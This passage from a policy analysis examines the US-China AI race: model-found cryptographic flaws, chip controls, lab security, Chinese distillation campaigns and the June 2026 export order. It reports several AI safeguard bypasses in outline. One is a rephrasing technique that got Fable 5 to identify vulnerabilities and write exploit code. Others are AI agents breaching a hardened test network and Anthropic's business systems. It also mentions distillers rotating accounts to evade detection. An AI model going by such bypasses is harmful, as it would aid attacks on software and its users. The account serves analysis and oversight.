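At $168 each, attacking 10,000 networks like Zero Energy would cost about $1.7 million, which a country with far fewer chips than the United States could easily afford. In cyberattacks, having a better model may therefore matter more than running more copies. That weakens Parrack's case for the United States giving up some of its lead in models and relying on its advantage in compute.

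### Weaknesses in cryptography

Four days after the British test results came out, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. Each company had been testing its unreleased models and had found flaws in some of the cryptography that secures the internet. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, so organisations will have to replace the affected methods.

The companies said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies reported their findings to the government and now plan to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. They are keeping their methods secret and did not name the cryptography affected.

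Such a short statement gives outsiders little basis for judging how useful the weaknesses would be to a spy agency. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) takes the statement as a strong sign that no general collapse of encryption is near.

Earlier results were public but narrower. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described improved attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method, and on a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected systems in use. The HAWK work took the model about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

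A short lead in cryptography could benefit a country long after the lead ends. If a spy agency has recorded a rival's encrypted messages for years and then finds a way to break the encryption, it can read all of them, and the rival can't protect the old messages by switching to new encryption. But the discovery may not stay secret. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so a third could too, and they warn in their statement that American labs aren't the only ones doing research.

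In July the cryptographer Matthew Green argued that there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because organisations were already moving to new cryptographic methods (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### How long a lead in hacking lasts

An advantage in hacking shrinks as the other side finds and fixes its weaknesses. Software makers now fix hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the Linux project fixed more than a thousand in one month, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). In August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare, as Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported.

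Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders at first, because defenders can't yet use it as freely. This seems plausible, since an attacker loses little if an AI agent breaks something on a stranger's network, while a hospital's own agent could shut down its patient records. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that when Chismon made this argument in September, nobody had yet seen attacks rise as fast as the number of fixes.

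By late November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks. But *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses, often with cheap open models. The agency thought ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly all the attacks it saw. They were also easy to detect, although attacks using later tools may be harder to spot.

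So far, attackers haven't needed the best model to do damage. A lead should matter more against well-defended targets, such as military networks, but the public evidence for that comes mainly from tests. *Cyber chief* (NCSC, 2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years, but this is a forecast. *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026) mentions reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous AI against several government organisations in an Asian country in August. Booz Allen sells cyber services to the US government, so it has a reason to stress the threat.

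How much a lead protects a country depends on how quickly its defenders fix flaws. Suppose American defenders start fixing flaws as soon as the best American model can find them, and China gets an equally good model some months later. The table shows the share of those flaws still unfixed when China gets its model.

| Time to fix half of the remaining flaws | Two-month lead | Five-month lead |
|---|---|---|
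| Two months | 50% | 18% |
| Six months | 79% | 56% |

In this example, which uses invented figures, fast defenders with a two-month lead are slightly safer than slow defenders with a five-month lead. A slowdown that shortened the lead could still leave the United States safer if defenders used the time to fix their systems faster.

Using the lead for defence also makes it less useful for attack. When an American company finds and fixes a flaw in Linux, Chinese users can install the same fix, and American spies lose a possible way into their computers.

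### Faster science and new weapons

Feith told the Senate that AI would drive economic growth, innovation and military affairs. Feith gave two examples of a new kind of precise warfare: Israel's strikes on individual Iranian military and nuclear leaders in 2025, and Ukraine's use of autonomous drones against bombers deep inside Russia. But neither Israel nor Ukraine builds the world's best general-purpose models. The operations are evidence that good intelligence and cheap drones matter, and much weaker evidence that a country needs to lead in frontier AI.

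The work on cryptography shows that AI can already speed up some research with military uses. Claims about physical weapons are more speculative. In the September 2025 ChinaTalk interview *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra suggested that the US national laboratories could use their decades of experimental data to build a new system for scientific discovery. He also thought AI might soon improve materials and manufacturing, but said it was hard to know how.

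Amodei warns about Chinese AI-driven drones. Bauschard objects that a country would also need minerals, factories, engineers and trained military units to make and use such weapons, and that a high benchmark score doesn't supply them.

Suppose a new drone normally takes 12 months to design and 24 months to put into mass production. A country whose AI cuts the design time to two months gets its drones after 26 months. A rival without such AI still needs 12 months for the design, but if it can convert its factories in eight months, it gets its drones after 20.

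Faster research would matter more if the factories already existed and the design was holding up production. A software update that helps existing drones find targets despite jamming, for instance, could reach the front in days. A lead of a few months is therefore more likely to matter for weapons software than for the number of weapons.

### AI workers

A country can also use AI as a workforce. Chhabra said in the 2025 interview that Anthropic's engineers were already using its coding model for about 90% of their tasks. This is one AI company's account of its own product, and he expected other businesses to take longer. He said national security work also involves a lot of coding, especially for cyber operations.

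Chhabra expected "transformative capabilities" within three years and thought that even a 60% or 70% chance of them would justify preparing. If AI could do most office work, the number of AI workers a country could run would depend on its compute, and the United States has about five times as much as China. A lead of some months in model quality would matter less, because companies take years to reorganise around a new technology.

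Suppose a new generation of models eventually raises a country's output by 10%. The gain arrives evenly over five years in the United States and over four in China, where it starts six months later. The United States is one percentage point ahead when China starts. China catches up 30 months after the United States started, even though its models were never better than the American ones.

### How the two armies obtain AI

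The Defense Department gave contracts to Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others in 2025, though it has since fallen out with Anthropic over limits on military use. Chhabra said that bringing in a chatbot wouldn't be enough and that the agencies would also have to take on "the much harder task" of redesigning some of their work around the models. The reported near miss over a Chinese cargo ship in the spring is an example of what can go wrong when people trust a model too easily.

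China's army is seeking advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons, according to the annual report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission considers these chips critical to China's push for "intelligentised warfare", the army's term for war fought with AI (AsiaOne, *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs*, 2026). It also thinks export controls are keeping the army behind (Stan, *US report*, 2026).

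Purchase records supply more specific evidence:

- In October 2026 a Chinese university with close ties to the army bought Nvidia H200s despite being on a US export blacklist, according to AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026).
- A blacklisted supercomputing centre in Jinan also obtained Nvidia products in 2026, as Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) found. The broadcaster's Chinese-language report identifies them as RTX 5090 graphics cards and DGX Spark desktop computers.
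- Two blacklisted universities close to the army bought servers from Super Micro, according to a Reuters report that Feith cited in his testimony.

An older study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology looked directly at army purchases. It searched thousands of records from 2020 and could identify 97 AI chips, nearly all American-designed. The records predate the broad chip controls and would not include secret purchases.

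These cases are good evidence that blacklisted institutions can still get American chips, but they don't show what the chips are used for, since the universities and the Jinan centre also do civilian research. According to ChinaTechNews' *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite U.S. blacklist, records show* (2026), some American lawmakers fear that such chips could speed up weapons design and intelligence analysis.

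China's army may not need to buy many chips itself. Chhabra argues that Chinese technology companies stopped resisting the security services after Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, disappeared from public view. He expects companies that already sell cloud computing to those services to sell them AI as well. If this inference is right, and it is a reasonable one, the quality of China's commercial models would matter more to its army than any single purchase of chips.

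### Chips in weapons and chips for training

The chip in a drone or missile has to be small and use little power. It runs a trained model for a narrow task, such as recognising a vehicle. Factories with older equipment can often make these chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of data-centre chips working together for weeks or months. American export controls mainly target data-centre chips, so they do little to keep processors out of Chinese drones.

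Armies also use data-centre chips to simulate nuclear explosions, design weapons and run large models for planners and analysts. In the ChinaTalk interview, host Jordan Schneider guessed that only 0.5% to 2% of the chips are used directly for nuclear modelling and similar work. Chhabra said that weapons design was the easiest use for people to understand when the controls began in 2022, but that it used too few chips for the controls to affect it much.

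One percent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk counted is 28,000. Even if the controls halved China's total, a military with first claim on the chips could still get that many. The controls can weaken China's military mainly by limiting how good Chinese companies' models are and how many copies those companies can run. Both depend on the national supply of compute, which would hardly change if the controls stopped one university's purchase.

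### Electricity, factories and adoption

The main objection to judging a country's power by its AI models is that the country also needs the means to use them. The table compares the United States and China using figures from Chan's April 2026 testimony.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Data centres will need 426 terawatt-hours in 2030, about 9% of national demand | Added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025 |
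| Robots | Leads in self-driving software, with some of the best robotics models | One company, Unitree, made over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025 |
| Adoption abroad | Earns far more from its models | Leads in downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for open models |

China's advantage in electricity is very large. About 80% of its new capacity is solar and wind, which on average produce much less than their maximum. Even if all the new plants ran at only a fifth of capacity, they would supply 108 gigawatts, more than twice the average of 49 gigawatts that American data centres will need in 2030. China still needs chips to use this power for AI. The extra electricity helps most by letting Chinese companies run less efficient chips, such as Huawei's, in larger numbers.

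China's lead in manufacturing comes from its suppliers. Factories that already make batteries, sensors and motors for electric cars can also make robot parts. Robotics is also a main target of a new $138 billion state investment fund. Chan thinks American companies may struggle to produce robots on the same scale. But 5,000 humanoid robots are very few compared with China's industrial workforce, and Chinese carmakers are still only experimenting with them on assembly lines. The United States is strong in AI models, and better models might make the robots useful.

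The adoption figures are the hardest to interpret. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen, which is a success for China's open models, but the savings go to an American company. Downloads show whose models people choose, but they don't measure which country's factories and offices become more productive. Beijing's figure of 90% adoption by 2030 is a target, and companies can meet it without becoming more productive.

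The Chinese state can direct money to robots and expect companies to serve the army, but it has also kept Chinese labs from buying American chips they wanted. The United States has more private money and better models, but companies building data centres there have to wait for permits, transformers and grid connections.

Supporters of a race can reply that these comparisons assume AI will leave factories much as they are. If AI could soon design better production lines and run them with robots, a lead in models might make up for weak manufacturing. Chhabra uses this possibility to argue against simply building more of today's infrastructure. But he also says one of his greatest worries is whether American factories, including defence manufacturers, will be ready to use the new capabilities when they arrive.

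## Whether private labs can protect an American lead

A better model gives the United States an advantage only until China has an equally good one. Private companies build and guard the leading American models, and a rival can catch up without repeating their research. It can steal a model's weights, learn the methods from a lab employee, or distil the model by training its own model on the answers.

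Stolen weights would be the most complete loss, and a thief could take even a model that the lab hasn't released. Chip controls would limit the damage, because China would still have fewer chips to run the model on. Weights are hard to take unnoticed because the files are so large. American labs keep the sizes of their models secret, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy them in a little over six hours at one gigabit per second, but the copy would take 26 days if the lab limited everything leaving its secure computers to a total of ten megabits per second.

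Methods are much easier to take to another lab, because a researcher who changes jobs still remembers how the old lab trained its models. By the earlier formula for the American lead, a lab that learns a method for doubling the results from each chip gains almost four months, about the whole lead on general tests. Some employees also take documents. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

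Distillation gives a less exact copy, and it works only on models that the lab lets people use. But it doesn't require a break-in or a spy, and it is the only one of the three with detailed public numbers.

### RAND's security levels and the labs today

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, lists 38 ways to attack a lab, from bribing employees to exploiting software flaws. It also defines five levels of security by the attackers each would probably stop.

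| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, one year, $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

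Nobody could reach level 5 in 2024, and Nevo and colleagues expected it to take years of development and help from national security agencies. Four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, so a state that wanted their best model might consider $1 billion a low price for stealing it.

Labs publish little about their security, partly because the details would help attackers. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections, including limits on how fast data can leave the computers that hold its weights. The company meant them to stop criminal groups and most corporate spies, but didn't claim they would stop highly skilled insiders or a state that singled it out. That standard is close to RAND's level 3. No frontier lab appears to have published an outside assessment that puts it at level 4 or 5.

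In October 2026 Parrack wrote that the labs were not on track to withstand a state attacker and would probably need help. He relied on the RAND report, which doesn't cover what the labs have done since 2024. Better evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave security as one of its reasons for delaying pretraining in November 2026. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, but the company evidently wasn't satisfied with its defences.

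RAND's table may also understate what a small group can do now. In Britain's test in December 2026, a model broke into a hardened network for $168. No defenders were watching the network, so the result doesn't apply directly to a frontier lab. But an attack that needed ten experts in 2024 may soon need one person and some computing time, and a lab that doesn't improve its security will become easier to steal from.

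### An arrest at OpenAI and a break-in at Anthropic

On 9 October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives used. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (October 2026). The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the device could have picked up plans and research methods, which limits on outgoing data would not protect.

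Cathedral, a security startup, said the same month that its AI agents had taken less than 12 hours to enter Anthropic's business systems through another company's software. They reached salary records and internal messages, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details, but said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations. It also accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

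The break-in is not evidence that anyone could have stolen Claude's weights, and it may show that Anthropic keeps them well separated from its office software. But salary records and private messages would help a spy agency decide which employees to approach. A frontier lab also can't close itself off like a weapons laboratory, because it has customers, suppliers and thousands of staff.

### What the labs say Chinese companies copied

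OpenAI complained to a House committee on 12 February 2026 about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American labs. According to the Taipei Times (2026), the company had detected new ways around its defences. The News International adds that OpenAI linked some accounts to DeepSeek employees.

Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June, Anthropic told senators and White House officials that operators linked to Alibaba's Qwen lab had run a larger campaign, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude*. Anthropic's September report named seven Chinese labs and gave a much higher figure for Alibaba, according to ThePrint and CyberScoop.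 The table combines these figures with the breakdown by company in SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*.

| Company accused | Period | Exchanges with Claude | Fraudulent accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Up to February 2026 | Over 150,000 | About 24,000 for the first three companies together |
| Moonshot | Up to February 2026 | Over 3.4 million | |
| MiniMax | Up to February 2026 | Over 13 million | |
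| Alibaba | 22 April to 5 June 2026 | Over 28.8 million | Almost 25,000 |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | Over 151 million | Over 3,500 at the peak |

The two periods for Alibaba overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Each account averaged about 26 exchanges a day in the spring and more than 800 at the summer peak, when the accounts together made nearly 3 million a day. Accounts that busy should be easier to spot, but the total still passed 151 million exchanges.

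These are Anthropic's own counts, and SCSP, a think tank that wants stronger measures against distillation, points out that nobody has independently verified them. The US government supports the general accusation. In a joint advisory in September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies, called distillation the "critical core" of their AI development, and said the Chinese government probably knew about it. The agencies accused Z.AI (also called Zhipu) of distilling billions of tokens from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Beijing called the advisory groundless.

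The advisory's timeline is unreliable. It says DeepSeek collected data for R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but the models it lists as sources include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek had already published the first version of R1 in January 2025. The agencies may have merged several campaigns into one.

The claim about Kimi K3 could be true of the last stage of its training, but not of the building of its base model. Fable 5 was available for three days in June 2026 and then again from 1 July, and Moonshot released K3 later in July, so the company had at most a few weeks to collect the data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions one illicit distillation case involving a Fable- or Mythos-class model, but does not name Moonshot in connection with it.

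### How much distillation helps

Distilled data can't replace pretraining. At 2,000 tokens per exchange, 151 million exchanges come to about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. But a lab that already has a good base model needs far fewer examples to teach it a skill. In January 2025 DeepSeek greatly improved several small models, some made by Alibaba, by training them on about 800,000 examples from R1. By that standard, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would be enough to improve a model substantially.

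The number of exchanges attributed to each company doesn't match the quality of its models, though. Moonshot has built the best open-weight model with about a ninth of the exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in the spring alone, and DeepSeek has stayed competitive with very few. The counts cover different periods and include only exchanges with Claude, so they are a rough guide at best. SCSP also warns that we can't tell from a narrowing benchmark gap how much progress came from distillation and how much from Chinese engineering. The labs' figures are good evidence that Chinese companies badly wanted the outputs of American models, but weaker evidence that the companies would be far behind without them.

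A model copied through distillation may also keep much of the original's ability without its developer's safety restrictions, according to Just Security, and anyone can use it once the copier publishes the weights. Researchers at the think tank CNAS (2026) call distillation a strategic vulnerability and say that the Chinese army unit responsible for psychological warfare against Taiwan has worked with a company on a system that uses DeepSeek's models. That is evidence of military use, but it does not show that the useful part of the model came from an American lab.

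### Why one lab can't stop it alone

When Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours, according to Just Security. When the company released a new version of Claude, MiniMax reportedly redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within a day. The copiers use intermediaries to hide the source of their requests and spread them over several American providers. If one lab tightens its checks, they can send more requests to the others.

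Stricter checks also annoy customers. Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against making their products easy to use. Suppose a lab has ten million accounts, of which 5,000 belong to distillers. A filter that catches 90% of the distillers and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else would flag 4,500 distillers and about 50,000 honest customers. The lab would then have to ban about 11 honest customers for every distiller, or pay staff to investigate all the flagged accounts.

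The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that labs share what they know about suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers. Sharing helps against distillers who move between providers. Altered answers would make the copied data less valuable, but honest customers flagged by mistake would also get worse answers without knowing it.

A lab can protect a model completely against distillation by never releasing it, but then American businesses can't use it either. Keeping the model in-house also doesn't protect its weights from theft.

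The government has done less about distillation than about chips. In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned in a memo described by ASIS International that foreign companies could use distillation to sell models that look as good on selected tests at a fraction of the cost. But Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June that export controls did not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation. That month the government used export controls on AI models against an American company.

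### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of organisations that defend software. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against hacking and other dangerous uses.

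In a letter received on 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Chow (2026) notes in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* that this included Anthropic's own foreign-born employees. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States much like sending it abroad.

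Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone but kept its older models running. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*, calls the order the first export control on specific AI models, as opposed to chips.

The letter did not give detailed reasons. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it understood officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found that rephrasing a request could get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

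Talks between Anthropic and the Commerce Department lasted more than two weeks. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). Anthropic described these partners as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic began restoring general access to Fable 5 the next day.

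Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports the company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. The company also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious ways to bypass those safeguards, and computing power for joint research.

### What the order cost and what it protected

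The order seems to have protected very little. Foreigners lost access to an American model because of something that a Chinese model could also do. Anthropic tested older and weaker models and found that many could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that eight, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code.

Anthropic had a stake in that result, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that a group of leading security experts made the same argument. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as nothing new.

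The best defence of the order is that officials didn't know this on 12 June. Fable 5 had the same underlying abilities as a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release widely, and someone had already claimed on X to have broken its safeguards. If there was even a small chance that a technique could unlock all of its hacking skills, a short shutdown might have been worth the disruption. But a ban on foreigners was poorly suited to that danger, since an American criminal could have used the same technique. The ban ended up covering Americans too, but only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users.

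The shutdown may have had a benefit that officials didn't mention. If Moonshot was distilling Fable 5, it lost access for more than two weeks, until Anthropic made the model available again.

Customers lost access to the model because of the order, and a filter added afterwards blocks more of their harmless programming requests. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners that the government had approved. Fortune (2026) suggested that labs might hesitate to release new models and that foreign customers might look for alternatives. After June 2026, a foreign hospital or bank has a reason to prefer an open-weight model that Washington can't switch off, and the best open-weight models are Chinese.

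Anthropic itself recovered. A forecaster at FutureSearch estimated that the end of the order undid between half and three-quarters of the harm to the company's worst-case prospects. In November Anthropic held the largest initial public offering on record and was worth about $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

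The uncertainty may do more lasting harm. Anthropic said it had worked with the US government to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, yet the order came three days after the launch. Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, saw "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking" in the episode. In a post quoted by CyberScoop, he said the same bureau had a permissive policy on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a legal process with clear rules.

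### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic was already in a dispute with the administration over the military use of Claude. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. After contract talks broke down, the Defense Department declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March 2026 and began looking for other AI providers. The label lets the department exclude a supplier from its systems.

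In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, but on 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

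The rulings don't directly contradict each other, because the cases concern different laws. An official can have lawful power to exclude a supplier and still violate the Constitution by using another power to punish it. The government's own policy is harder to reconcile. In June the Commerce Department relied on Anthropic's ability to switch off its models, while the Pentagon told the appeals court that such control was a danger. Both had a point, since a general doesn't want a supplier to be able to change a model during an operation, but a company that can't change or withdraw a model can't fix its safeguards either.

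The dispute also shows another reason why a company's lead may not be one the country can use. The Pentagon gave up a leading American model even though no foreign spy had stolen it. That was a loss of military capability, even if people who support Anthropic's limits think it was justified.

### Voluntary standards or binding ones

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose their auditors a month before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

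The accord can start quickly because it doesn't need Congress, and its standards could cover protection against theft. But the commitments are voluntary, and a company has less to lose from a theft than the country does. Suppose a stolen model would cost its maker $20 billion and the United States $200 billion, and that spending $5 billion on better security would cut the chance of theft in a year from 10% to 2%. That would save the company $1.6 billion on average, too little to justify the spending commercially, but it would save the country $16 billion. These figures are invented, but the gap between private and national losses is a reason to require better security by law or subsidize it.

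A binding security rule would protect careful labs from competitors that take fewer precautions. If Anthropic alone makes its researchers work under strict limits, it may fall behind OpenAI. Applying the same limits to every lab would remove that disadvantage, though all of them may lose some ground to China. Congress could require security level 4 in stages and tell the intelligence agencies to help. The main difficulty is writing rules that stay useful, because a checklist written in 2024 would not have covered teams of AI agents looking for ways to break in.

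Binding standards can reduce distillation too. If every provider has to check large customers and share the names of banned ones, copiers can't just move to the least careful lab. But they can still download American open-weight models and train on those, which is usually lawful.

### Government staff inside the labs

Inspectors stationed at a lab can see rule violations that an annual audit may miss. Amodei has offered to let in outside evaluators, and the SAFE AI Act would send in government ones. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a commentary in Tech Policy Press, argues that the comparison with bank supervisors counts against Amodei's version. Banks accept supervisors because the law requires it and the fines for refusing are large. An invited evaluator can only report what it sees, and the company can withdraw the invitation.

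Karpf also doubts that evaluators would stay independent. He has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who have the same skills as the company's staff and sit beside them, but earn a fifth of that salary, will eventually apply to join them. Government inspectors would have the legal power Karpf wants, but their lower salaries would make this problem worse. Congress could pay them more or make them wait some years before joining a company they had inspected.

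Every inspector is also one more person who could leak secrets. If 1,000 people at a lab can reach its weights or best methods, and each has a one in 5,000 chance of leaking them in a given year, the lab has an 18% chance of at least one leak that year. Adding 50 inspectors raises that to 19%, while limiting access to 200 people lowers it to 4%. The inspectors would therefore reduce the overall risk if they got the lab to remove access for more than 50 people.

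### State ownership

The government could also take over the labs. A small shareholding, like the roughly 10% stake it took in the chipmaker Intel in 2025, would bring in money but give it little control over security. Full ownership would let officials classify research, require security clearances and put the computers on guarded sites. It would also end the mismatch between what a company loses from a theft and what the country loses.

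But state secrecy has a mixed record. Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall passed designs from the Manhattan Project to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of the American plutonium bomb in 1949. Edward Snowden took a huge number of documents from the NSA, one of the agencies that now advise the labs. State ownership makes some attacks harder, but it can't rule out theft by insiders.

The labs would also lose many of their researchers if clearances were required. According to MacroPolo's *Global AI Talent Tracker*, 38% of the leading AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. The June order briefly cut Anthropic's foreign employees off from the company's best models. A similar permanent rule would push some of them to leave, and Chinese labs would be glad to hire them.

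The deeper objection to a state laboratory is that it would concentrate power, because it would have much less room than a private company to refuse the government. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, and then defend itself in court, because it was a separate company. The California ruling is evidence that officials might use security powers to punish a company for what it says. Katzke and Futerman doubt that democracy would survive a decisive AI advantage, and their doubt applies most strongly if one government controls both the army and the best AI.

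Private ownership also concentrates power. A few unelected executives decide how their companies use models that could break into most networks. But several labs compete, and courts and Congress can overrule them, whereas fewer people could overrule a state that owned all the labs.

### Whether slowing down would buy enough time

Parrack thinks slowing frontier AI development would give the labs time to improve their security, perhaps with government help. His argument is stronger the worse their security is. In the slowdown model given earlier, if Chinese labs can copy nearly everything, the United States gains almost nothing by racing ahead, so it would lose almost nothing by slowing down.

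Slowing down also leaves each model exposed to theft for longer. Suppose a lab replaces its best model every four months. If China steals the model after three months, it matches the best American model for only one month. If the lab replaces its model every eight months instead, the same theft lets China match it for five. Slowing down therefore helps only if the lab spends the extra time on security, and a speed limit on its own doesn't require that.

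Time is also short. By Lifland's estimates, Amodei's waiting period would delay progress by at most five months, while level 5 needs years of work. A few months could still be enough for the labs to slow outgoing connections, give fewer people access and agree on common checks for new customers. These steps would make theft and distillation harder, and Congress could require them without nationalizing the labs.

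To reach level 5, the labs would need intelligence agencies to test their defences and investigate spies, and the agencies would learn a great deal about the models. A law could let the agencies do this work without letting them use a model or order it offline. A separate body could keep the power to withdraw dangerous models, but it would have to give written reasons, and the labs would have a quick appeal to a court. Anthropic had neither protection when it received the Commerce Department's letter in June.
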